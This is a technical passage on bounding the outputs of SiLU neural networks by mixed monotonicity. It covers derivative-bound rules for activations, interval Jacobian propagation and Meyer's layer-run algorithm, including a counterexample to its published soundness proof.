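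This function meets the three conditions. If the arguments are equal, the interval is a single point and $g$ returns $f(x)$. As $x$ rises towards $y$, the interval shrinks, so its minimum cannot fall. Once $x$ passes $y$, the interval grows, so its maximum cannot fall. Raising $y$ has the opposite effect. Since $g(\underline{x}, \overline{x})$ and $g(\overline{x}, \underline{x})$ are the true minimum and maximum, no decomposition function can give a narrower interval, so Coogan calls this one the tightest. He states the version for several variables, which exists for every continuous function. *Tight Decomposition Functions for Continuous-Time Mixed-Monotone Systems with Disturbances* (2020) proves a counterpart for continuous-time systems.

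Mixed monotonicity therefore excludes few functions, but it is hard to find a decomposition function that gives narrow bounds and is easy to evaluate. Evaluating the tight decomposition function for a whole network requires finding the network's exact minimum and maximum over a box, which the bounds were meant to avoid. Coogan warns that even where a formula exists, it often consists of separate cases whose number generally grows exponentially with the number of variables.

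This difficulty does not arise for a single SiLU neuron, because the tight decomposition function is the repaired rule of interval bound propagation. On $[-3, 1]$ this function gives an interval narrower than SiLU's total variation of 1.146, so no difference $p(x) - q(y)$ can reproduce it. Fingerhut and colleagues use networks of the difference form and leave more general forms to future work.

The correspondence extends to whole networks. Tahir proves that if $g_1$ and $g_2$ are decomposition functions for $f_1$ and $f_2$, then

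$$g(x, y) = g_1\big(g_2(x, y),\ g_2(y, x)\big)$$

is one for the composition $f_1(f_2(x))$. A linear layer has the decomposition function $W^+x + W^-y + b$, with the weights separated by sign as in interval bound propagation. Alternating this with the tight decomposition function for SiLU, layer after layer, reproduces the repaired interval method step by step. Interval bound propagation on a SiLU network is thus itself a mixed-monotonicity bound. Each of its pieces is as tight as possible, and all of its looseness comes from composing them.

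On a single neuron, Meyer's bound is never tighter than the repaired interval rule, so it can improve on that rule only by treating several layers as one function. For example, if two identical SiLU neurons receive $x \in [0, 1]$ and the output is $y = h_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}h_2$, then $h_1 = h_2 = \varphi(x)$ and the true range of $y$ is $[0, 0.366]$. Interval propagation bounds both neurons by $[0, 0.731]$ and returns $[-0.366, 0.731]$, which is three times as wide. For Meyer's bound, SiLU's derivative lies in $[0.5, 0.9277]$ on this interval, so plain interval arithmetic places the derivative of $y$ between $0.5 - 0.464 = 0.036$ and $0.928 - 0.25 = 0.678$. These derivative bounds also suffer from dependency loss, since the true derivative lies between 0.25 and 0.464. But both bounds are positive, which is enough for the method to find the exact range by evaluating the network at $x = 0$ and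 $x = 1$.

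## What the activation's derivative must look like

The SiLU examples above all started from bounds on the derivative, such as $[-0.0998, 0.9277]$ on the pre-activation interval $[-3, 1]$. A program needs these bounds for every neuron, and the pre-activation interval varies with the neuron and the input box. Meyer's method computes the bounds with a short rule that works for any activation whose derivative has a certain shape.

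### Bounds that exist and bounds that a program can find

Meyer presents the method as applicable to every Lipschitz-continuous activation. Lipschitz continuity guarantees that bounds on the derivative exist, but it does not give their values. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks with Uncertain Parameters* (Meyer, 2023) separately requires that the activation be Lipschitz-continuous and that its derivative have a shape from which a program can compute the bounds on any interval.

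The tightness of the output bound depends heavily on which slope bounds the program uses. For one SiLU neuron on $[0, 1]$, the true range is $[0, 0.731]$. If the program has only the Lipschitz constant, about 1.0998, the slope could be anything in $[-1.0998, 1.0998]$, and Meyer's bound is $[-1.100, 1.831]$, about four times as wide as the true range. Using SiLU's smallest and largest slopes over the whole real line, $-0.0998$ and $1.0998$, narrows this to $[-0.100, 0.831]$. Only the local slope bounds for this interval, $[0.5, 0.9277]$, give the exact range, because they show that SiLU never decreases there.

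The derivative also only has to be bounded on the intervals that occur, so the activation need not be Lipschitz continuous on the whole real line. For example, the squared ReLU, $\max(0, x)^2$, has no global Lipschitz constant because its slope, $2\max(0, x)$, grows without limit. On $[-1, 3]$, however, the slope lies between 0 and 6, and the method can use those bounds.

### The local-bound rule

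The shape that Meyer asks for is the three-piece condition. A function $h$ satisfies it if there are points $t_{\min} \le t_{\max}$ such that $h$

- never rises to the left of $t_{\min}$, where it reaches its global minimum,
- never falls between $t_{\min}$ and $t_{\max}$, where it reaches its global maximum, and
- never rises to the right of $t_{\max}$.

Either outer piece may be absent, in which case $t_{\min} = -\infty$ or $t_{\max} = +\infty$. For the mixed-monotonicity bound, $h$ is the derivative $\varphi'$ of the activation. The user supplies $\varphi$, $\varphi'$, $t_{\min}$ and $t_{\max}$. For comparison, Meyer notes that VeriNet, a verifier based on linear relaxations, uses several hundred lines of code to find the best relaxations of sigmoid-shaped functions.

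On an interval $[\underline{z}, \overline{z}]$, the smallest and largest values of $h$ are then

$$\min h = \begin{cases} h(t_{\min}) & \text{if } t_{\min} \in [\underline{z}, \overline{z}],\\ \min(h(\underline{z}), h(\overline{z})) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad \max h = \begin{cases} h(t_{\max}) & \text{if } t_{\max} \in [\underline{z}, \overline{z}],\\ \max(h(\underline{z}), h(\overline{z})) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

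This is Meyer's Proposition 3. The repaired interval rule for SiLU is the same formula with $h = \varphi$ instead of $h = \varphi'$.

Meyer gives no proof, but three cases cover the minimum. If $t_{\min}$ lies in the interval, $h$ takes its global minimum there. If the interval lies to the left of $t_{\min}$, $h$ never rises on it, so the right end gives the minimum. If the interval lies to the right of $t_{\min}$, $h$ can rise only before $t_{\max}$ and fall only after it. Points before $t_{\max}$ are therefore at least as high as the left end, and points after it are at least as high as the right end, so one of the ends gives the minimum. The argument for the maximum is the same with the directions reversed.

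The first case fails if $t_{\min}$ is only a local minimum. The cubic $h(x) = 3x - x^3$ falls until $x = -1$, rises until $x = 1$ and falls again, so it has the right sequence of pieces. On $[-2, 3]$ the rule would return $h(-1) = -2$ as the minimum, but $h(3) = -18$. The rule skips the right endpoint because $t_{\min}$ lies inside the interval. Anyone adding an activation therefore has to check the tails of the derivative as well as its turning points.

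### SiLU's derivative

With $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ for the sigmoid, the product rule gives

$$\varphi'(x) = \sigma(x)\big(1 + x(1-\sigma(x))\big), \qquad \varphi''(x) = \sigma(x)(1-\sigma(x))\big(2 - x\tanh(x/2)\big).$$

The factor $\sigma(1-\sigma)$ is always positive, so $\varphi''$ has the same sign as the last bracket. The product $x\tanh(x/2)$ is zero at $x = 0$, increases as $x$ moves away from zero, and reaches 2 at $x \approx \pm 2.3994$. The derivative $\varphi'$ therefore decreases until $x \approx -2.3994$, increases until $x \approx 2.3994$, and then decreases again.

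*Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* gives the same two points in the form $x = -\log((x-2)/(x+2))$ and rounds them to $\pm 2.4$. Substituting $\tanh(x/2) = 2/x$ into $\varphi'$ gives a slope of $(x+2)/4$ at either point, so the smallest slope is about $-0.0998$ and the largest about $1.0998$. These two slopes add up to 1 because differentiating $\varphi(x) - \varphi(-x) = x$ gives $\varphi'(x) + \varphi'(-x) = 1$.

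Far to the left, $\varphi'$ approaches 0 from below, and far to the right it approaches 1 from above. Neither tail goes beyond the local minimum or maximum, so both are global and SiLU satisfies the condition.

| Pre-activation interval | Extreme points inside | Bounds on SiLU's slope |
|---|---|---|
| $[-3, 1]$ | $-2.3994$ | $[-0.0998,\ 0.9277]$ |
| $[-1, 3]$ | $2.3994$ | $[0.0723,\ 1.0998]$ |
| $[3, 5]$ | none | $[1.0265,\ 1.0881]$ |
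| $[-4, 4]$ | both | $[-0.0998,\ 1.0998]$ |

On $[-4, 4]$, a program that looked only at the two ends would get $[-0.0527, 1.0527]$, which is too narrow on both sides.

### Other activations

The next table gives the extreme points for other activations. The last three come from the test networks of Kern and colleagues.

| Activation | $t_{\min}$ | Smallest slope | $t_{\max}$ | Largest slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
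| ReLU | $-\infty$ | 0 | $+\infty$ | 1 |
| tanh | $-\infty$ | 0 (limit) | 0 | 1 |
| ELU: $x$ for $x > 0$, else $e^x - 1$ | $-\infty$ | 0 (limit) | $+\infty$ | 1 |
| GELU | $-1.4142$ | $-0.1289$ | $1.4142$ | $1.1289$ |
| Mish | $-2.2564$ | $-0.1125$ | $1.4906$ | $1.0885$ |
| HardSwish | $-3$ | $-0.5$ | $3$ | $1.5$ |
| LiSHT: $x\tanh x$ | $-1.1997$ | $-1.1997$ | $1.1997$ | $1.1997$ |
| AtanSq: $\arctan(x)^2 - x$ | $-0.7654$ | $-1.8239$ | $0.7654$ | $-0.1761$ |
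| LogLog: $1 - e^{-e^x}$ | $-\infty$ | 0 (limit) | 0 | 0.3679 |

As $x$ increases, the slopes of ReLU and ELU never fall, while those of tanh and LogLog rise to a single peak and then fall. The slope of AtanSq falls, rises, and then falls again, because its $\varphi''$ has the sign of $1 - 2x\arctan x$.

GELU, Mish and LiSHT have the form $\varphi(x) = x\,s(x)$, like SiLU, where the gate $s$ is a rising function. One argument covers all four. The second derivative is

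$$\varphi''(x) = 2s'(x) + x\,s''(x) = s'(x)\big(2 + x\rho(x)\big), \qquad \rho(x) = s''(x)/s'(x).$$

Suppose $\rho$ is decreasing. To the right of zero, $x\rho(x)$ is nonnegative until $\rho$ becomes negative, and decreases from then on. The mirror image holds to the left of zero. So $2 + x\rho(x)$ is positive around zero and changes sign at most once on each side, which gives the three pieces. $\rho$ is decreasing for GELU, where $\rho(x) = -x$, for LiSHT, where $\rho(x) = -2\tanh x$, and for Mish, where $\rho(x) = 1 - \sigma(x) - 2\sigma(x)\tanh(\ln(1+e^x))$. Solving $2 + x\rho(x) = 0$ gives the extreme points in the table, which are exactly $\pm\sqrt{2}$ for GELU. The derivatives of GELU and Mish have the limits 0 and 1, like SiLU's, and LiSHT's has the limits $-1$ and 1. In each case both limits lie between the smallest and largest slopes, so the extremes are global.

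ReLU has no derivative at $x = 0$, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1, but assigning any value from 0 to 1 there keeps $\varphi'$ non-decreasing. The choice affects only intervals that start or end exactly at zero, where a poor choice makes the bounds looser but keeps them valid.

HardSwish needs more care because its extreme slopes occur at jumps in its derivative. It equals 0 for $x \le -3$, $x$ for $x \ge 3$ and $x(x+3)/6$ in between, where its slope is $(2x+3)/6$. The slope drops from 0 to $-1/2$ at $-3$ and from $3/2$ to 1 at $3$. Differentiating the definition branch by branch gives $\varphi'(-3) = 0$. On $[-4, -2]$ the rule then finds $t_{\min} = -3$ inside the interval and returns the slope bounds $[0, 0]$, as if HardSwish were constant there. Meyer's bound therefore uses the values at the left and right ends as its lower and upper limits and returns $[0, -1/3]$, whose lower limit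 is above its upper limit. Defining $\varphi'(-3) = -1/2$ and $\varphi'(3) = 3/2$ fixes this. The slope bounds on this interval become $[-1/2, 0]$, and the output bound is the exact range, $[-1/3, 0]$.

HardSwish resembles SiLU but gives looser bounds, even with the correct slopes. On $[-3, 1]$ its minimum slope is $-0.5$, compared with $-0.0998$ for SiLU, so the error term is 2 instead of 0.4. The resulting bound, $[-2, 2.667]$, is about 4.5 times as wide as the true range, $[-0.375, 0.667]$, compared with about 1.7 times for SiLU.

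### Which activations fail the condition

Meyer found only two activations in the literature whose derivatives violate the condition, the binary step and the Gaussian. The search included all the non-monotone functions in an earlier review. The nine activations in the table support the claim that the condition is broad, but other exceptions exist.

The binary step is not Lipschitz-continuous. Its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump from 0 to 1, so the derivative bounds don't capture the change in the function. If a neuron with this activation feeds an output through the weight $-1$, the derivative bounds are $[0, 0]$, and the rising rule returns $[0, -1]$ on $[-1, 1]$. Interval bound propagation handles the step easily because the step never falls. Linear relaxations can also handle jumps, and Kern and colleagues include the similar sign function in their framework.

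The Gaussian activation $e^{-x^2}$ has the derivative $-2xe^{-x^2}$, which rises to $0.858$ at $-0.707$, falls to $-0.858$ at $0.707$ and rises again. This is the reverse of the required order, but Meyer points out that $-\varphi'$ satisfies the condition, so a very similar approach works. The same formula applies, because reversing the sign swaps minimum with maximum and $t_{\min}$ with $t_{\max}$, and Proposition 3 treats the two symmetrically. A user can run the same code with $t_{\min} = 0.707$ and $t_{\max} = -0.707$.

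Sine is an exception. It is Lipschitz-continuous with constant 1, so derivative bounds exist, but its derivative, the cosine, has infinitely many peaks and valleys. A program that stores only the peak at 0 would return $0.284$, the larger endpoint value, as the largest slope on $[5, 8]$, but the true maximum is 1, at $2\pi \approx 6.283$. A correct rule checks whether the interval contains any multiple of $2\pi$, where the cosine is 1, or any odd multiple of $\pi$, where it is $-1$. Kern and colleagues have the same problem with their relaxations of sine and similarly consider only the solutions within the neuron's interval.

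Another exception is dSiLU, which is SiLU's derivative used as an activation. *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* introduced it, and a network of dSiLU units in that paper raised the best average score on a variant of Tetris by 20%. The derivative of dSiLU is SiLU's $\varphi''$, which has a peak at 0 and equally deep valleys of about $-0.0369$ at $x \approx \pm 3.436$. It falls, rises, falls and rises again, which is one piece too many for the rule, and changing its sign does not help. If the program stores only the left valley, the rule returns $-0.0323$ as the minimum on $[3, 5]$, when the true minimum is about $-0.0369$.

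*Three Decades of Activations*, a 2024 survey of 400 functions, places SiLU in a class of functions $x\,s(x)$, where $s$ can be any sigmoidal gate. Some of these gates don't give the derivative the required shape. For example, the gate $\tfrac12\sigma(x-5) + \tfrac12\sigma(x-15)$ rises in two stages. The slope of $x\,s(x)$ is then about $0.88$ at $x = 5$, $0.57$ at $x = 10$ and $2.63$ at $x = 15$, so the slope has a valley between two peaks.

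For all of these continuous exceptions, the user can list every point where $\varphi'$ switches between increasing and decreasing. The program then evaluates $\varphi'$ at the two ends of the interval and at each listed point inside it, and takes the smallest and largest values. The three-piece condition is the case where two listed points are enough.

SwiGLU does not fit Meyer's layer formula, as noted earlier, but its derivative raises no new difficulty. With $a = Vx$ and $b = Wx$, entry $i$ of its output is $a_i\,\varphi(b_i)$, and the derivative of this entry with respect to an input $x_j$ is

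$$\varphi(b_i)V_{ij} + a_i\,\varphi'(b_i)W_{ij}.$$

A program can bound every factor here, using Proposition 3 for $\varphi$ and $\varphi'$ and interval arithmetic for $a_i$. Meyer's main bound (Proposition 2) would then apply. For instance, if $a$ and $b$ vary independently with $a \in [1, 2]$ and $b \in [0, 1]$, both partial derivatives of $a\,\varphi(b)$ are non-negative, and the bound is the exact range $[0, 1.462]$. However, Meyer's algorithm does not cover this case, because it assumes that each layer applies its activation entry by entry.

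### Concave, then convex, then concave

A differentiable function is convex where its slope rises and concave where its slope falls. The three-piece condition on $\varphi'$ therefore means that the activation is concave up to $t_{\min}$, convex from $t_{\min}$ to $t_{\max}$, and concave afterwards. Tanh has no first piece, and ReLU has only the convex piece.

Wilhelm, Wang and Stuber (2022), in *Convex and Concave Envelopes of Artificial Neural Network Activation Functions*, divide SiLU and GELU in this way for global optimisation rather than verification. They give the inflection points as about $\pm 2.39935$ for SiLU and $\pm\sqrt{2}$ for GELU, which Meyer's rule also uses.

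Linear relaxations depend on where the activation is convex and where it is concave, because this determines where a chord or a tangent is a valid bound. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) relaxes GELU separately on its concave and convex regions, split at $\pm\sqrt{2}$. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) distinguishes input ranges that contain one inflection point of GELU from wider ones.

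A mistake about convexity can make a relaxation unsound. Wilhelm and colleagues list the activation SELU as convex, and for a convex function the chord between the ends of an interval is an upper bound. SELU equals $1.0507x$ for positive $x$ and about $1.758(e^x - 1)$ otherwise, so its slope drops from 1.758 to 1.051 at zero and it isn't convex there. On $[-1, 1]$, the chord is about $-0.030$ at $x = 0$, where SELU is 0, so the chord isn't an upper bound. Under the three-piece condition, SELU has $t_{\max} = 0$.

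Meyer's four items are also enough for the generic linear relaxation of Kern and colleagues, which needs either a Lipschitz constant or the points where $\varphi'$ equals a given slope. The larger absolute value of the two extreme slopes is a Lipschitz constant. A strictly monotone piece of $\varphi'$ takes a given slope at most once, so bisection can find the point. Kern and colleagues report that their relaxations take 154 lines of code for a set of activations that takes 1,340 lines in $\alpha$-CROWN, a leading verifier. Meyer's 2021 argument that mixed monotonicity requires much less from the user than linear relaxations do was fair for the tools of the time, but it is weaker as a comparison of the two methods.

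The two methods differ more in how much they depend on local information. When Kern and colleagues replaced local Lipschitz constants with a single global one, their method verified only one fewer property on their handwritten-digit networks. Meyer's bound loses more, as the SiLU neuron on $[0, 1]$ showed, because it needs local bounds to make the error term disappear.

The rule could also be tighter. It encloses $\varphi'$ between two constants over the whole interval, whereas *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) encloses the derivative between two sloping lines. Finding those lines also requires the derivative's inflection points, which for the sigmoid are at about $\pm 1.317$, so the user has to analyse one more derivative.

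### Rounding the extreme points

Meyer gives SiLU's extreme points to four decimals, as $\pm 2.3994$, while the exact values begin $\pm 2.399357$. The slope at the rounded point is slightly less than the true maximum, so the rule returns an upper bound that is too low. The error is only about $8 \times 10^{-11}$, because the derivative is flat at its peak and the error grows with the square of the distance from it. This is below the resolution of single-precision numbers near 1, but well above that of double precision. If the interval contains only one of the rounded and exact points, one of its ends lies between them, so the error is no larger.

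Rounding the extreme slopes does more harm. The largest slope is about $1.099839$, so a stored value of $1.0998$ would be too low by about $4 \times 10^{-5}$, almost 500,000 times as much. The cruder values $-0.1$ and $1.1$ from the 2017 paper are safe because both are rounded outwards. A program could safely store $-0.09984$ and $1.09984$, returning the upper value whenever the interval touches $[2.3993, 2.3994]$ and the lower value whenever it touches $[-2.3994, -2.3993]$.

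The slopes at the ends of the interval also need outward rounding. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes how interval arithmetic rounds outward at every operation. Computing SiLU's derivative as $(1 + e^{-x} + xe^{-x})/(1+e^{-x})^2$ gives infinity divided by infinity in single precision once $x$ is below about $-84$. The equivalent form $\sigma(x)(1 + x(1-\sigma(x)))$ avoids this.

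The looseness of the bounds may not make up for such errors. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this on a related method, which uses a Lipschitz constant to certify that no small change to an image alters its classification. The certifier computed in exact arithmetic, but the networks ran in single precision. For three ordinarily trained networks, Murray found false certificates only for minuscule changes, of size $4 \times 10^{-8}$ to $2 \times 10^{-6}$, and none for test images at the standard sizes. Murray then gave a digit classifier large biases that cancel in exact arithmetic. The certifier still issued certificates for 9,549 of 10,000 test images at the standard size of 0.3, and at least 24 of them were false.

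Outward rounding inside the verifier cannot prevent this, because the errors arise when the network itself runs. Szász and colleagues also distinguish bounding the exact network from bounding the deployed one. Murray notes that a network in floating-point arithmetic is not even Lipschitz-continuous, because rounding can change its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and adds a separate bound on the rounding error. The theory does not yet cover SiLU, because it applies only to activations that a computer evaluates without rounding, such as ReLU.

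## Derivative bounds for the whole network and the search over runs of layers

The local-bound rule bounds the slope of one activation on one interval, but Meyer's Proposition 2 requires bounds on every partial derivative of the function it is applied to, which may span many layers. The chain rule gives these bounds, because the Jacobian of a network is a product of its weight matrices and the activation slopes between them. However, when intervals replace the slopes, the bounds tend to get looser with every layer.

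### The chain rule with intervals

Let $NN(k,l)$ be the partial network that consists of layers $k$ to $l$, with input $x^{(k-1)}$ and output $x^{(l)}$. Its Jacobian is

$$J(k,l) = D^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\,J(k,l-1),$$

where $D^{(l)}$ is the diagonal matrix of the slopes $\varphi'(z_i)$ in layer $l$, and $J(k,k-1)$ is the identity matrix. To extend the bounds by one layer, a program takes four steps:

1. It bounds the pre-activations $z = W^{(l)}x^{(l-1)} + b^{(l)}$, separating the weights by sign as in interval bound propagation.
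2. It applies the local-bound rule to $\varphi'$ on each pre-activation interval, which gives slope bounds $[s_i, t_i]$ for neuron $i$.
3. It multiplies $W^{(l)}$ by the interval matrix for the preceding layers. The lower bound is $W^+\underline{J} + W^-\overline{J}$ and the upper bound is $W^+\overline{J} + W^-\underline{J}$.
4. It multiplies row $i$ of the result by $[s_i, t_i]$. The product of two intervals $[a,b]$ and $[c,d]$ runs from the smallest to the largest of $ac$, $ad$, $bc$ and $bd$.

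The fourth step needs all four products because SiLU's slope can be negative. Doing the third step before the fourth can give tighter bounds. Suppose a neuron with slope in $[0.5, 0.9]$ has weights 1 and $-1$ on two quantities that both have derivative 1. Adding first gives a derivative of 0. Multiplying each weight by the slope interval first gives $[0.5, 0.9] - [0.5, 0.9] = [-0.4, 0.4]$, because interval arithmetic then lets the two occurrences of the slope vary independently.

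The widening shows up in a small network with two SiLU neurons per layer. A single input $x \in [0,1]$ feeds both neurons of the first layer with weight 1 and no bias. In every later layer, each neuron has weight 1 on its counterpart in the previous layer, weight $-\tfrac14$ on the other neuron there, and bias 0.2. The two neurons in each layer therefore have equal outputs. All pre-activations stay in $[0,1]$, where SiLU's slope lies in $[0.5, 0.9277]$. Each later layer multiplies the true derivative by $\tfrac34$ times a positive slope, so the output rises with $x$ at every depth.

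The next table uses these slope bounds for every neuron. Its last two columns show the bounds on a neuron's output from applying Proposition 2 once to all layers so far, and from applying it once to each layer in turn.

| Layer | Bounds on the derivative | True output range | One application to all layers | One application per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $[0.500, 0.928]$ | $[0, 0.731]$ | $[0, 0.731]$ | $[0, 0.731]$ |
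| 2 | $[0.134, 0.745]$ | $[0.110, 0.508]$ | $[0.110, 0.508]$ | $[0.009, 0.668]$ |
| 3 | $[-0.048, 0.660]$ | $[0.161, 0.373]$ | $[0.113, 0.421]$ | $[0.021, 0.609]$ |
| 4 | $[-0.198, 0.623]$ | $[0.186, 0.296]$ | $[-0.012, 0.494]$ | $[0.036, 0.555]$ |
| 5 | $[-0.328, 0.624]$ | $[0.198, 0.255]$ | $[-0.130, 0.583]$ | $[0.051, 0.506]$ |

By the third layer the bounds no longer determine the sign of the derivative, although its true value is always positive. The cause is again dependency loss, now in the derivatives, because step 3 subtracts a quarter of one neuron's derivative from the other's without using the fact that the two are equal. The true derivative shrinks from layer to layer while the gap between its bounds grows.

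Trained networks have the same problem. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2018) say in *RecurJac* that Jacobian bounds are very loose when each layer's bound is derived from the next in this naive way. They also report that Fast-Lip, an earlier layer-by-layer method for ReLU networks, gives useful robustness guarantees only for networks with fewer than four layers. Computing the exact worst case instead is impractical. They cite a proof that finding the largest $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient is NP-complete even for a ReLU network with one hidden layer.

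### Whole network or one layer at a time

Applying Proposition 2 once to the whole network preserves the hidden neurons' shared dependence on the input, because both corners are real inputs and the neurons' values at each corner occur together. However, the bounds include an error term that grows with the Jacobian bounds. In the example, the method is exact at layer 2, where the derivative's sign is still known, but at layer 5 it returns an interval of width 0.713 for a true range of width 0.057.

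Applying the mixed-monotonicity bound to each layer separately requires bounds on only that layer's Jacobian, and these are tight. But each layer starts from a box, so dependency loss builds up from layer to layer, as in interval bound propagation. In the example, the layer-wise bound is wider than the whole-network bound up to layer 4 but narrower at layer 5.

A division in between can give tighter bounds than either extreme. Grouping layers 1–2 and 3–4 and leaving layer 5 alone gives $[0.110, 0.374]$ at the output, which has a width of 0.264, compared with 0.713 and 0.456 for the extremes. Each group is short enough for its derivatives to keep their signs, and only two intermediate boxes lose the dependence between neurons. Meyer notes that the tightest division can't be known in advance because it depends on the network and the input box.

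### Algorithm 1

Meyer's answer is to try them all. A network of $L$ layers has $2^{L-1}$ divisions into consecutive groups, but only $L(L+1)/2$ different partial networks occur in them. For ten layers there are 512 divisions and 55 partial networks. For $L = 3$ the six partial networks are:

| Ends at layer | Partial networks | Box for the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $NN(1,1)$ | the one interval vector |
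| 2 | $NN(1,2)$, $NN(2,2)$ | intersection of two |
| 3 | $NN(1,3)$, $NN(2,3)$, $NN(3,3)$ | intersection of three |

The algorithm goes through the layers in order, and at layer $l$ it first computes the slope bounds. For each starting layer $k$ from 1 to $l$, it then extends the Jacobian bounds of $NN(k,l-1)$ by one layer and applies Proposition 2 to $NN(k,l)$ over the box already found for $x^{(k-1)}$. This gives $l$ boxes for $x^{(l)}$. The algorithm keeps their intersection, which is also the input box for every partial network that starts at layer $l+1$. A dependency preserved by $NN(1,2)$ can therefore tighten all the bounds computed from layer 3 onward.

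Intersecting the intervals from different runs can give a narrower interval than any single run gives. At layer 4 of the example, the intersection of the two intervals in the table is $[0.036, 0.494]$, which takes one endpoint from each.

### Soundness, and a gap in the published proof

The idea of the proof is that every box contains the true outputs, so their intersection does too. Meyer's 2023 paper presents this as an induction over the layers, for an extended version of the algorithm. The induction has a gap, and the algorithm as printed can return wrong bounds.

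Proposition 2 requires derivative bounds that hold over the whole input box. The printed algorithm computes the slope bounds of layer $l$ once, from the intersected box for $x^{(l-1)}$, and uses them for every partial network that ends at layer $l$. That box covers the values that the original inputs can produce, but it may not cover the values that $NN(k,l)$ produces from its own input box, which also contains combinations of hidden values that never occur together. The corners where Proposition 2 evaluates the network are often such combinations.

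A three-layer SiLU network shows the failure. Let $x \in [3,5]$. Both first-layer neurons compute $h_1 = h_2 = \varphi(x)$, which lies in $[2.858, 4.967]$. The second layer computes $u = \varphi(h_1 - h_2 + 4)$ and the third computes $y = \varphi(u - 5)$. Since $h_1 - h_2 = 0$, $u \approx 3.928$ and $y \approx -0.273$ for every $x$ in this range.

At layer 2, $NN(1,2)$ gives $u \in [3.793, 4.063]$ and $NN(2,2)$ gives $[1.643, 6.095]$, so their intersection is the first interval. The third pre-activation then appears to lie in $[-1.207, -0.937]$, to the right of SiLU's minimum, where the slope is positive. The algorithm therefore treats $NN(2,3)$ as increasing in $h_1$ and decreasing in $h_2$ throughout its box, and evaluates it at the corners $(2.858, 4.967)$ and $(4.967, 2.858)$ without an error term. But at the first corner the pre-activation is $-3.357$, far to the left of the minimum,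 where SiLU is decreasing.

| Partial network | Bounds on $y$ as printed | Bounds on $y$ with its own slope bounds |
|---|---|---|
| $NN(1,3)$ | $[-0.286, -0.261]$ | $[-0.286, -0.261]$ |
| $NN(2,3)$ | $[-0.113, 0.821]$ | $[-0.576, 1.284]$ |
| $NN(3,3)$ | $[-0.278, -0.264]$ | $[-0.278, -0.264]$ |

The printed interval for $NN(2,3)$ does not contain the true output. The error is detectable here because the three intervals have no point in common, but an intersection that was only slightly too small would go unnoticed.

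To fix this, the program takes the slope bounds of layer $l$ for $NN(k,l)$ with $k < l$ from the output box of $NN(k,l-1)$ instead of from the intersection. For $k = l$, it uses the intersected box for $x^{(l-1)}$, which is that partial network's input box. The program then calls the local-bound rule once per partial network rather than once per layer, which adds little work.

With this change the induction works, in two stages. The first stage shows that the box computed for $NN(k,l)$ contains its output for every point of its input box. Fix $k$ and suppose this holds for $NN(k,m)$ for all $m$ from $k$ to $l-1$. Then every pre-activation that arises from the input box, at any layer from $k$ to $l$, lies in the interval from which the program took the slope bounds. The slope bounds and their interval product with the weights are therefore valid at every point of the box. This satisfies the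 condition of Proposition 2, so the computed box contains all outputs of $NN(k,l)$. The same argument proves the base case $l = k$, where there are no earlier layers.

The second stage shows by induction that the intersected box at each layer contains every value the network can produce there from the original input box. This is true for the input. Suppose it is true for all layers before $l$, and take any input in the original box. For each $k \le l$, the network's value at layer $k-1$ lies in the input box of $NN(k,l)$, so by the first stage its value at layer $l$ lies in the box computed for $NN(k,l)$. The value at layer $l$ therefore lies in all $l$ boxes, and so in their intersection. Taking $l = L$ proves that the final bound is sound.

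### What the optimality claim covers

Meyer states that the final interval is the least conservative that Proposition 2 can give for any division of the network into consecutive partial networks. The reasoning is that the algorithm also applies the proposition to every partial network in a given division, starting from a box at least as small.

A smaller box can give a looser result if it changes the corners used in Proposition 2. If the corners stay the same, shrinking the box cannot loosen the result, because the function values and the error term both move in the right direction. But slightly narrower derivative bounds can change the sign of their centre, which changes the corners. For example, $f(x) = 0.3 - 0.6x$ has range $[-0.3, 0.3]$ on $[0,1]$. Derivative bounds of $[-1, 1.0001]$ have a positive centre and give $[-0.7, 0.7]$, while the narrower bounds $[-1, 0.9999]$ have a negative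 centre and give about $[-1.3, 1.3]$.

The claim also covers only Proposition 2 with Jacobian bounds from the interval chain rule. Other methods can give tighter intervals, even for one layer. For the single SiLU neuron on $[-3, 1]$, the repaired interval rule is exact, while Proposition 2 gives a looser interval. A program can include the repaired rule's interval in the intersection at each layer with little extra computation. The result is then guaranteed to be at least as tight as interval bound propagation, which the printed algorithm does not guarantee for SiLU.

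### Operation count

Meyer gives the complexity as $O(L^2)$, which counts the partial networks, but the work within each one also grows. Suppose all layers, including the input, have $n$ neurons.

Extending one Jacobian by a layer requires multiplying an $n \times n$ weight matrix by an $n \times n$ interval matrix. If the interval matrix is represented by centres and radii, this takes two ordinary matrix products, or $2n^3$ multiplications. All the extensions together take about $L(L-1)n^3$ multiplications.

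The corner evaluations take more computation for deep networks. Each output of a partial network has its own pattern of signs, so it may need its own pair of corners, and a layer with $n$ neurons can need $2n$ runs through the partial network. Each run only has to compute one output of its last layer, so a run through $m$ layers takes about $(m-1)n^2$ multiplications. The total over all partial networks is about $\tfrac13(L^3 - L)n^3$ multiplications.

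For ten layers of 100 neurons, the Jacobians take about 90 million multiplications and the corners about 330 million. Interval bound propagation takes about 200,000, some 2,100 times fewer than the two combined. The combined count grows as $n^3L^3$, the same rate that Meyer later fitted to running times of the version with uncertain weights.

The bounds stay sound if some partial networks are skipped, because intersecting fewer intervals never gives a smaller interval. A program can therefore consider only runs of, say, at most three layers, so that the number of partial networks grows in proportion to $L$ instead of $L^2$. This would lose little in the five-layer example, because the derivative signs are unknown from the third layer on anyway.

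### Other ways to bound the Jacobian

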